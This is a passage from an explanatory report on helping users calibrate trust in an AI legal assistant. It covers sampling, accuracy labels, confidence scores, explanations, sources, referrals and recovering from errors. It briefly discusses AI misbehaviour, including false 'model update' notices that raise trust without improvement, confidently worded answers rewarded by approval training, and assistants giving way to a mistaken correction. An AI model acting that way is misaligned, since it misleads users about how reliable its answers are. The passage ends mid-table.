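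A sensible plan is therefore to include mistakes but not start with one. In the set of 20, the two wrong answers could come eighth and fifteenth. Nourani and colleagues also propose showing both right and wrong examples at the start, so that users don't see an unrepresentative run by chance, but they did not test this. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the proportion of wrong examples should be chosen carefully.

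### Familiar tasks first or mixed in

Pareek and colleagues recommend building trust on familiar tasks before users move to unfamiliar ones, but their experiment mixed the two from the start. Lu and Yin began with the questions people felt sure about. Both studies found carry-over, but neither compared the two arrangements, so the choice between them has to rest mostly on practical grounds.

If the solicitor starts with familiar tasks, she sees some of the assistant's mistakes before she acts on anything she can't check. This also takes little time, since at 200 English questions a month she would get through 20 in about two working days. The disadvantage is that six months later she might still be relying on what she learned in the first week, possibly about a different model.

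Mixing in familiar tasks throughout gives her new evidence about the assistant, including any sign that it has got worse. But users may react to each answer separately, a possibility that the results from Pareek and colleagues leave open. If they do, her decisions on New York law will depend partly on whether the assistant's last answer on English law was right.

Her ordinary work mixes the two kinds of question anyway. So the designer has to decide whether to hold back her New York questions for the first couple of days and whether to schedule later checks. Doing both takes little effort, and the later checks matter more as the model improves.

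### What a run of right answers proves

Suppose the solicitor checks ten answers and finds no mistakes. If each answer has the same chance *a* of being right and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* answers is *aⁿ*:

| True accuracy | No errors in 10 | No errors in 30 | No errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
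| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | almost never |

Ten correct answers are good evidence against an accuracy of 60%, but they do little to distinguish 95% from 90%. If she first thought those two equally likely, the ten answers should raise her confidence in 95% only from 50% to 63%. On New York law, 90% accuracy would mean five more wrong answers a month than 95%.

The table also shows how much first impressions depend on luck. With a 95% accurate assistant, 40% of users see at least one mistake in the first ten answers, and the rest see none. Some users will therefore begin with a worse opinion of the same product, which is another reason to choose the first 20 questions deliberately.

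When a run of checks finds no errors, the designer can estimate how high the assistant's error rate could still be by finding the rate at which such a run would happen only one time in 20. That rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so the error rate could be as high as about 10% after 30 clean checks, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300.

Few users will check that many answers carefully. If the assistant is 99% accurate on English law and the solicitor carefully checks 30 answers a month, she will find a mistake about once every three months. If it were 98% accurate, she would find one about every seven weeks, and she would need years to tell the difference. A long run without mistakes also gives her good reason to check less, which makes her less likely to notice a change in accuracy.

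All of this concerns English law. A clean run there says nothing about New York law unless the designer has measured the accuracy gap.

### Checks with known answers

Ordinary use gives the solicitor almost no feedback on the assistant's answers about New York law, so she rarely sees its errors. The designer can provide feedback by adding *known-answer checks* to her ordinary work. These are questions that a specialist has already answered. For each one, she reads the assistant's answer, decides whether to act on it or refer it, and then sees the specialist's answer. In the experiment by Zhang, Lee and Carter, people who got feedback learned where the AI was an expert.

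Some precautions are necessary:

- The solicitor should know in advance that checks will appear, and the system should reveal each one before she can send anything to a client.
- The wrong answers should be mistakes the assistant has really made, mixed with right answers so that referring everything doesn't pass as good judgement.
- She should know that the checks contain more errors than her real work does.
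- The designer should retire a question once she has seen it, since she may remember the answer.

Suppose she gets five wrong New York answers a month in this way and refers four of them. Her success rate that month is 80%, but with only five cases her true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. A single month's result can therefore teach her something, but it is nearly useless for measuring how well she does. After a year at the same level, with 48 of 60 referred, the range narrows to between 68% and 88%.

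These checks can't teach her to judge questions of New York law. She may have had no way to tell that an answer about the meaning of a clause was wrong. But if she accepts a wrong answer about enforceability after learning to refer those questions to someone else, either the training hasn't worked or she has stopped following it, and the designer can address either problem.

### Pooling results across users

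A single solicitor has too few checks to measure a low error rate, but a firm may have enough. If 20 solicitors each send one New York question a month to the specialist, the firm has 60 marked answers after a quarter and 240 after a year. At £500 an opinion, this costs £1,500 per solicitor per quarter.

A program should pick the question at random, after the assistant has answered it. If the solicitors pick, they will send questions they find doubtful, which are likely to be harder than average, so the pooled result would make the assistant look worse than it is. The opinions they request in the normal course of work have the same bias. Those opinions are still useful for finding kinds of mistake, as long as their error rate isn't taken as the overall one.

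The firm's New York attorneys are a cheaper source of checks, because they know the tasks that are unfamiliar to the solicitor. If they note whether the assistant's New York answers were right, the designer can build a record that the solicitor could not produce. The attorneys probably ask harder questions than she does, and some of their corrections will be wrong, so a specialist should review a sample. The designer should also count repeated questions once, because 20 people asking about the same standard clause test only one answer.

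Pooling gives the solicitor evidence about the AI's answers on New York law that doesn't depend on her own checking, but rare errors remain a problem. If the AI is 99% accurate, there is a 55% chance that a quarter's 60 answers contain no mistakes, and a 9% chance that even a year's 240 contain none.

### When a tested sample can stand for the rest

Lawyers in the United States already have guidance that allows testing to replace some later checking. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on lawyers' use of generative AI, doesn't bind an English solicitor, but it addresses her problem. It states that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller subset, by comparing its summaries with the contracts, and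 found the summaries accurate.

The opinion also allows less verification when a lawyer's "prior experience" with a tool gives her a reasonable basis for relying on its results. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the rules on AI in New York's courts, paraphrases this as prior testing. Testing is the safer standard, because the solicitor could use the assistant's New York answers for two years without anyone checking one of them.

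Suppose she has 500 contracts to summarise, compares 60 of them with the assistant's summaries, and finds no mistakes. If she chose the 60 at random, that is decent evidence about the other 440, though not proof. If 22 of the 500 summaries were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. If she took the first 60 in the folder, and they all came from one client's template, she has mainly learned how the assistant handles that template.

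A random sample can also include too few of the contracts that matter most. If 400 of the contracts are English and 100 are from New York, about 12 of the 60 sampled will be from New York. Even if 20 of the 100 New York summaries were wrong, checking 12 at random would miss all 20 about 6% of the time. She should sample the two kinds separately and check a larger share of the New York contracts than of the English ones.

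The checker must also be able to spot the mistakes. As with cited sources, a reader can catch an invented case but not one that the AI left out. Williams calls these errors of commission and omission, and points out that finding an omission means redoing the work. This isn't a problem in the opinion's example, because the lawyer has the contract, which contains everything a summary could omit. For a question of New York law, the missing material could be anywhere in the state's case law, and the solicitor wouldn't know where to look. She can test summaries herself but needs the specialist to test legal research. The opinion allows this, since lawyers may use other people's expertise to meet their duties.

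Checking a random sample from a defined batch of generated documents lets you estimate how many in the batch are wrong. Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each one is a particular piece of writing and a judgement about it doesn't generalise. This is right about single documents, since one accurate summary doesn't make the next one accurate. But Williams also calls for error rates and shared benchmarks, which would be of little use if nothing generalised.

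Users still have other duties after a good test result. For example, where a New York judge adopts the court system's model rule, which took effect in June 2026, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

### Engineers who extended their use gradually

Most people who use AI at work get no plan like this and decide for themselves how much work to give it. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, studied how its own engineers and researchers decided this, surveying 132 of them and interviewing 53 in August 2025. Many described starting with simple tasks and handing over harder ones as their trust grew. They preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

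The staff disagreed about starting on familiar tasks, so this is weaker support for that approach than it first appears. Some kept to areas they understood so that they could check the results. Others used Claude mainly for work outside their expertise. One compared it to Google Maps, which they had first used only on unfamiliar routes and later trusted for their daily commute. Pareek and colleagues recommend the opposite order.

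It can work for navigation because a driver finds out quickly whether she has arrived. An engineer who asks for a database query in a language she doesn't know can at least run it and look at the results. The solicitor has no similarly quick way to test a New York indemnity clause. Running code isn't always enough either. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would have recognised.

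The study relies heavily on what employees said about their employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong views about Claude may also have been more likely to respond. Anthropic's usage logs fit their accounts. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that its coding tool took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The logs show that people delegated more, but not whether they were right to. The models were changing too, and those in use then are now well out of date. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Anthropic advises teams to keep re-examining the balance between trust and verification for this reason, and to keep experts involved in legal review and security-sensitive code.

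Some of the engineers worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude, and a few solved problems without it to maintain those skills. The solicitor could do the same by answering a handful of English questions each month before she looks at the assistant's answers. This would keep her in practice, and the designer could use her answers to update the list of tasks she can judge.

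## What the system should show when the user cannot judge the answer

Once the solicitor is using the assistant in ordinary work, New York questions come up among English ones, and the assistant gives fluent answers to the New York questions that she can't judge. The designer decides what else she sees. The main options are the assistant's accuracy on this kind of question, its confidence in this answer, wording that sounds assured or cautious, an explanation, sources she can open, and a referral to the New York specialist.

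An accuracy figure can correct the expectation she brings from English law, but to work out which New York answers are right, she needs information that differs between right and wrong answers.

Most experiments on these options gave laypeople tasks on which they had some idea of the answer, such as judging whether a review was positive. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, chose such a task on purpose because they expected people who knew nothing about a task to rely on the model blindly, and thought that situation unrealistic. The solicitor is close to that situation on much of New York law, so the results below may not fully apply to her.

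### Accuracy on this kind of question

The designer can put a test result beside the answer, such as "36 of 60 answers on New York law were right". The solicitor then has to compare that 60% with her break-even accuracy, which was 83% in the earlier example, where an opinion cost £500 and a mistake cost £3,000.

People respond to such figures, but only slightly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave 1,994 people the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. Some saw no accuracy figure, and the others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of cases. Every group saw the same model predictions.

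He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that people who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Agreement with the model rose from about 75% to about 80% of final predictions. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no clear difference compared with giving no figure.

This is a problem for a designer who hopes that showing "60%" will make the solicitor rely less on the system's answers. If the figure made her accept five fewer of her 100 New York answers, and those five were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, she would avoid about two of the 40 wrong ones. She might well react more strongly, since a mistake costs her client thousands of pounds. Yin and colleagues found no effect of stakes, but their highest stake was a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction.

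To test whether people struggle to understand percentages, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju used analogies to explain a loan-prediction system's 75% accuracy. In studies of 281 and 248 people, the analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability at the task, which no explanation of the AI's accuracy would correct.

A description of where the AI tends to fail may work better than a number. For the solicitor, it might be "often wrong about whether a New York court would enforce a clause". Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of how people respond to false answers from AI and report that such descriptions helped people catch errors in three domains. They add that the evidence is still limited, and that no study they reviewed compared a risky subject with a safer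 one.

Articles 13 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

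The solicitor's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts research and interpret the law, not AI that helps private lawyers. For a system that is covered, it looks like the provider would have to disclose a known 35-point gap between two subjects. But that disclosure belongs in the instructions, so the provider need not show the figure next to an answer.

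### Telling users the accuracy or letting them infer it

Pareek and colleagues left open whether it is better to show people an accuracy figure or to let them infer the AI's accuracy from familiar tasks.

Some evidence supports letting users infer the system's accuracy from its results on cases they can check. People give more weight to results on cases they have just worked through than to a figure from someone else's test. Halfway through the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants saw that the model had been right on 80% of the 20 cases they had just done. The model's stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to its prediction before they saw this result, and about 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% made no significant difference once participants had seen the model score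 55%, but it still mattered to those who had seen it score 100%.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the two kinds of figure directly, using the same dating task and 1,224 people. Stating 90% instead of 60% increased later switching by 0.19 standard deviations. Seeing the model score 95% instead of 55% on the first 20 cases increased it by 0.75 standard deviations. The observed scores were further apart, but their effect per percentage point was still about three times as large.

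However, these participants did not infer the model's accuracy either. They got no feedback on individual cases, and a screen showed them the model's score after all 20. They were therefore told both figures, one from a large test and one from a small set of recent cases, and they favoured the second, which is less precise. A score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 99%.

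The reason to tell her about the accuracy gap is that she can't detect it from the English answers, however carefully she checks them. Lu and Yin also found that people stopped using agreement as their main guide when they were given an accuracy figure.

Pareek and colleagues suggest instead using familiar tasks on which the AI is about as accurate as it is on unfamiliar ones, which would give her a truer impression. But the designer can only choose those tasks after measuring the AI's accuracy for New York, so the designer still has to pay the specialist even if users are left to infer that accuracy. Once the designer has the figure, there is little reason not to show it to users.

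Telling users therefore seems the better default, with matched tasks as a supplement where they exist. This is a judgement, because none of these experiments tested whether a stated figure for one kind of task outweighs a user's experience of another. The solicitor is in that position, and her months of good answers on English law might well influence her more than a label. A researcher could settle the question by giving one group the figure for New York law, a second group matched familiar tasks, and a third group both, then comparing which New York answers each group accepts.

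Until then, the designer can make the figure somewhat more persuasive by presenting it as a record of real cases. "Specialists marked 60 of this assistant's New York answers, and 36 were right" is closer than "60% accurate" to the observed results that influenced people in these experiments. The known-answer checks described earlier go further, because the solicitor sees the New York mistakes herself.

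### Confidence in the single answer

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. It can differ from one New York answer to the next, so it could in principle help the solicitor find the wrong ones. To use it, she has to notice the score, know how reliable it is, and decide how low it must be before she distrusts the answer.

Confidence scores helped somewhat in the experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. People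 with this help were also more accurate than both the AI and unassisted people on the other two tasks.

Of the eight mistakes the AI made on each set of 50 reviews, seven were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, so the scores were informative. But these participants could read a doubtful review and judge it for themselves, which the solicitor can't do with a doubtful answer. A low score is a reason for her not to rely on the answer, but it doesn't help her find the right one.

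In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the model's confidence scores affected people's beliefs about its predictions more than their decisions to follow them. Among people whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, those who saw high scores rated its predictions as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those who saw low scores did. The researchers found no reliable effect on how often people followed the model, and none at all once participants had seen its accuracy. People may have seen the confidence scores as guesses, while accepting the accuracy figure as fact.

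This is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it seems. Each participant saw either only scores above 80% or only scores between 50% and 80%, so the comparison shows how people respond to a model that is generally more confident, not whether they can use a low score to pick out one doubtful answer among many.

The scores also have to be calibrated, which means they match how often the answers are right. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's raw scores were poorly calibrated, and corrected them using cases they had held back. The designer would need marked New York answers to do the same. Suppose the assistant gives 40 of the 60 New York test answers a score of 90%, and the specialist finds that 26 of the 40 are right. A score of 90% on New York law then means about a 65% chance of being right, even if it means a 90% chance on English law. With only 40 answers, the true rate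 could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

If the scores are good enough, the solicitor doesn't need to see them. The break-even formula also works for a single answer, so the system can suggest a referral whenever the calibrated score is below 83%. This saves her from interpreting a percentage, which people in these experiments did badly.

### Assured and cautious wording

The designer can also express confidence in words. In their second study in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, Zhang, Lee and Carter varied how the AI phrased its explanations. People agreed with the AI more when its explanations were worded to endorse the recommendation and less when they were worded to create distance from it. This takes no effort from the user, since she responds to the tone as she reads.

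For the same reason, it can mislead her without her noticing. Suppose the solicitor would accept 70 of 100 New York answers, 42 of them right and 28 wrong. If cautious wording on every answer reduces this to 50, and she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, she accepts 30 right and 20 wrong. She makes eight fewer mistakes, but pays for opinions on 12 more right answers, and 40% of the answers she accepts are still wrong.

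Caution helps the user choose between answers only if it is more common on wrong ones. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant sounds cautious on 50 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. If the user accepts 30% of the cautious answers and 70% of the rest, she accepts 50 answers, of which about 16 are wrong. If she accepted 50 at random, about 20 would be wrong.

Training a system on people's approval may reward confident wording. The designer should therefore base how confident an answer sounds on calibrated scores or on the system's results for that kind of question, and should set the phrases in advance. Otherwise the solicitor may mistake a habit of style for a warning.

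A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes is the weakest version of this option. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a notice also gives the company limited legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

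### Explanations

An explanation gives the AI's reasons, or something that looks like them. It is harder to use than any other text on the screen because the user has to follow the reasoning and spot where it goes wrong. If she can't, a well-written explanation may simply persuade her.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence score. For the reviews, the system highlighted the words or sentences behind its answer. For the law school questions, it showed short arguments that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book. Some participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer. Others also saw reasons for its second choice, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

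None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw only its confidence. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

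Participants liked the explanations even though seeing them did not improve accuracy. On the law school questions, some participants saw human-written reasons for the AI's answer, and also for its second choice when its confidence was low. Of these, 63% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. A designer who chose by user satisfaction would therefore have added the explanations.

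Explanations have not worked better where people find the answer hard to judge. In *Who's the Author?* (2025), Bao, Baumler and colleagues asked 95 people to work out who had written a text, with or without explanations of the AI's answer. No type of explanation improved overall accuracy. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju let people discuss an AI's advice with a conversational system, and a version that used a language model increased over-reliance. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave people the illusion of understanding. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a study in which 136 people identified birds, found that such explanations and people's own expertise both affected how they relied on the AI.

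Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper cited by *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph on why a New York court would enforce a clause gives the solicitor little help, because she would need to know New York law to find the gap in it.

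Explanations may still be useful for other purposes. Papantonis and Belle found that showing uncertainty was enough to improve participants' accuracy, but that explanations helped participants understand the model. The solicitor may also need reasons she can give her client in writing. The designer can keep the explanations one click away, below anything that helps the solicitor check the answer.

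### Sources she can check

A source lets the solicitor compare the answer with something other than the assistant. The link should go straight to the relevant passage so that she doesn't have to search for it.

The best evidence on language models comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched people think aloud while answering factual questions with a language model, to find which features of its responses affected reliance. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when they noticed inconsistencies in it.

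Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested an AI assistant that helped people check whether statements were true. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led to over-reliance, while showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. People can easily accept a verdict by default, but when they see only the evidence, they have to reach their own conclusion.

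The solicitor could also use inconsistencies if the system put the same question to the assistant several times and told her when the answers conflicted. A conflict is a good reason to refer the question. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the assistant may make the same mistake each time.

An answer that says "according to New York case law" without naming a case gives the solicitor an impression of evidence but nothing to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to a checkable answer. In 31.9% of them the answer invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Users may have seen more links than this, because some may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

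Users also asked for evidence or disputed the answer in only 28.7% of these exchanges. The records don't show whether they checked elsewhere, but a designer shouldn't assume that most people will look for a missing source.

Sources can still mislead the solicitor if they leave out a later case that overruled the one cited, or if she misreads a passage. The marking test described earlier would show how often this happens.

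### Referral to the specialist

A referral requires the least knowledge from the solicitor but costs the most. It is also the only option that provides an answer from someone who knows New York law.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft chief scientist humans and AI work better together than alone* describes a method that trains a model to make this kind of choice, deciding which cases it should handle and which a person should. In tests, the researchers reported 21–73% less loss, a measure of how bad the system's errors are, on classifying galaxies, and up to 20% better performance on a second task. Such methods usually assume that the person who receives a hard case can handle it. Here the solicitor using the system cannot judge the answer, so the system has to send the question to the specialist instead.

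The referral rule can be as simple as the kind of question. In the earlier test, the assistant was right on 27 of 30 New York questions about what a clause means and nine of 30 about enforceability. If her 100 monthly questions divide equally between the two, these are the expected costs:

| Rule | Opinions | Wrong answers acted on | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every answer | £0 | 40 (£120,000) | £120,000 |
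| Refer every question | £50,000 | 0 | £50,000 |
| Refer enforceability only | £25,000 | 5 (£15,000) | £40,000 |

Referring only the enforceability questions is cheapest, although she still acts on five wrong answers. If each mistake cost £7,000 instead, those five would cost £35,000 and referring everything would be cheaper. The designer should let the firm set these amounts, since a vendor can't know what a mistake costs each client.

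Referrals fail when users ignore them. If the system suggests one on every New York answer although 90% are right, nine opinions in ten will only confirm the assistant's answer, and the solicitor will learn to skip the suggestion. Referrals also fail if they are tedious to make. A button that sends the specialist the question, the contract and the assistant's answer would save the solicitor from explaining the matter again. The specialist should form a view before reading the assistant's answer, because it may influence the opinion the solicitor is paying for.

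### The same answer with two screens

Suppose the solicitor asks about a contract under New York law that limits a supplier's liability to $100. She wants to know whether the limit would hold if the supplier had been grossly negligent. One version of the product shows this:

> Yes. Commercial parties are free to divide risk between them, and a clearly worded limit covers gross negligence as well as ordinary negligence.
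>
> *Overall accuracy of this assistant: 95%.*

Another version gives the same answer with different information around it:

> **Ask a New York specialist before acting on this answer.** Send the question and contract now (£500).
>
> Yes. Commercial parties are free to divide risk between them, and a clearly worded limit covers gross negligence as well as ordinary negligence.
>
> *New York law: specialists marked 60 of this assistant's answers, and 36 were right (60%).*
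>
> *Check: Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp., New York Court of Appeals, 1992. Open at the passage on gross negligence.*

The answer is wrong. In *Sommer*, New York's highest court held that a party can't use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, and applied this to clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum. An English solicitor could easily miss the error, because English law has no general rule of this kind.

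The first screen shows 95%, which is above her break-even point of 83%, so acting on the answer looks sensible. The label is misleading because the figure comes from a test on questions about English law. A true average over her 200 English and 100 New York questions would not help much either. It would be about 83%, which is too low for English law, far too high for New York law, and almost exactly at her break-even point.

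On the second screen, 60% is well below break-even, and if she opens the case she will find that it contradicts the answer. That is partly luck, because if the assistant had cited a real case that upheld a limit for ordinary negligence, she might have read it, found nothing wrong and felt more confident. So the referral should stay on the screen even when the source seems to support the answer.

The designer can still improve the second version. If a new test confirms that the system is weak on enforceability, it should show "9 of 30" for this question instead of "36 of 60", and "27 of 30" without a referral for a question about what a clause means. With a record of 9 of 30, the designer might also hide the answer until the specialist has replied. The solicitor can't use the answer, and if it matches her hunch from English law, she may decide not to ask the specialist.

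## Responding to errors and changes of model

The label on the solicitor's screen, "36 of 60 answers on New York law were right", describes only the version of the assistant that the specialist marked. Sooner or later the solicitor will find a serious mistake in an answer on English law, or the vendor will replace the model. Either event may change the accuracy she should expect on New York law, but she can't work out the change from the answers on English law.

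### When an error should lower trust elsewhere

Suppose she asks about a 90-page English supply contract and the assistant says the contract has no cap on liability, although there is one on page 71. She will probably trust its next New York answer a little less. Whether she should depends on why it missed the cap. If the assistant reads only the first 50 pages of any document, it will miss things in New York contracts too, and she is right to trust it less. If it misreads the layout of one English standard form, its New York answers are as good as before, and trusting them less will lead her to pay for opinions she doesn't need.

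When an AI is faulty on only one kind of task, people seem to distrust it on other tasks too. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated AI's answer to each of 60 questions, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers beforehand.

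In one version, the screen labelled each question as trivia or mathematics, and the AI gave a run of confident wrong answers to only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other, even though participants could see after each question that the AI's answers to the other type were as good as before.

A single mistake is also weak evidence of a new fault. If the assistant is 95% accurate on English law, she should expect about ten errors in a month of 200 answers. Twenty or more would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so the designer should then look for a cause.

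### From an error to the tasks it affects

The designer can deal with the missed cap in four steps:

1. **Find the cause.** Ask the same question several times, then change one thing at a time. If the assistant finds the cap on page 3 but not on page 71, the length of the document is the likely cause.
2. **Find the unfamiliar tasks that share it.** Pick out the New York questions that involve long documents, and have the specialist mark a sample of them alongside some about short documents.
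3. **Tell users both.** They need to know what went wrong and which of their other tasks it affects.
4. **Fix the fault and retest.** Include new questions as well as the ones that failed, because a fix may work only on the known examples.

Suppose 15 of the solicitor's 100 New York questions involve long contracts. The specialist finds that 8 of 20 answers about long contracts are right, compared with 18 of 20 about short ones. The designer can tell her that the assistant may miss anything after page 50, in both English and New York contracts, and that she should refer New York questions about longer documents until the retest. She becomes more cautious about 15 questions instead of 100. The message should also list the answers about long New York contracts that she has already acted on, because she can't otherwise know that they need rechecking.

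Sometimes the designer won't find a cause, since a language model can get the same question wrong once and right the next time. In that case, the specialist can mark a new random sample of New York answers to see whether their error rate has changed.

### How slowly trust recovers

In the main experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the AI behaved normally for ten questions, gave five wrong answers in a row with at least 70% confidence, and then behaved normally for the remaining 45. Participants who saw this run of errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for those who did not. They were also worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% compared with 89%).

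The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. These are the results from question 41 onwards, long after the errors had stopped:

| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgements of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

The drop in bets after one error was not statistically significant. People who saw five errors could eventually tell when the AI was right almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

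This caution cost them money, because the AI had gone back to normal. But someone who doesn't know whether a fault is over has good reason to stay cautious, and five confident mistakes in a row would worry most people. The sessions lasted about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

The designer shouldn't respond to confident errors by making every answer sound doubtful. Participants who saw the AI give five right answers in a row with low confidence then earned 4.2 cents a question, close to the 4.0 earned by those who saw confident errors. Those who saw neither earned 5.2.

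The solicitor can regain trust in the English answers by checking them after the fix. The designer has to supply the evidence for the New York answers, for example by adding newly marked answers to the known-answer checks.

### What apologies, denials, promises and update notices do

Most products respond to a mistake with a message. The second half of the experiment by Pareek and colleagues tested how much a message can do without evidence to support it. Average trust had fallen by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale when the AI became mostly wrong. Participants then saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement of an update to the underlying model, or no message, with 30 people in each group for each task. Everyone then worked through ten more items, on which the AI was equally accurate for all groups, and rated their trust again.

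The table shows how much higher or lower trust ended up than among people who saw no message. The update figures come from the paper, and the others were calculated by subtraction, using the comparisons it reports.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised average trust above its level before the errors. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but only the update notice did significantly better than silence. The promise made almost no difference.

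Participants' comments suggest why. Some thought the apologetic AI seemed regretful, while others pointed out that it has no feelings. People found the denial deceptive because they had seen the mistakes themselves. "Who is to blame if not it?!" one asked. Several assumed that an updated model would be more accurate. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update notice also let people attribute the errors to a faulty model that had since been replaced.

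There had been no update, but the researchers added a six-second pause after the notice to make it more believable. The AI's accuracy then improved for every group, so the experiment can't show how long the extra trust would have lasted if the AI had stayed inaccurate. Some participants said the notice persuaded them only because the AI also did better. The solicitor could check for such an improvement on English law but not on New York law, where a false notice could raise her trust without her being able to tell that the answers were no better. Pareek and colleagues measured how the messages affected trust ratings, but do not report whether people also accepted more of the AI's answers on unfamiliar items.

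Users may think well of an update even when it makes the system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept their trust after an update reduced performance. Designers should therefore announce an update only if there has been one, and include the test results.

Studies of robots support only part of this ranking. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results, and in some studies no message fully restored trust. It also cites a navigation study in which explanations restored trust best when they attributed errors to outside factors. This gives vendors a reason to blame outside factors whatever the real cause. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than simpler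 messages do. Update notices may also lose their effect if the same mistakes keep returning.

An apology is more useful if it names the cause. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained the error, though they disagreed about the right response to invented facts. If the AI apologises for the missed cap with "Sorry, I didn't read past page 50" rather than "Sorry for the confusion", the solicitor knows which other answers to doubt.

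Pareek and colleagues tested denial only when the AI was wrong, so their result doesn't cover what to do when the solicitor corrects an answer that was right. The assistant should then show her the statute or case that supports the answer rather than apologise and give way.

### Why a more accurate model can lead to more mistakes

A genuine improvement can also cause harm, because users learn which answers need checking from the old version. Suppose half of the solicitor's 200 English questions concern termination and half concern indemnities. The old version was right on every termination question, so she stopped checking those, but she still checks every indemnity answer and catches all the mistakes. Then the vendor installs a new version:

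| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
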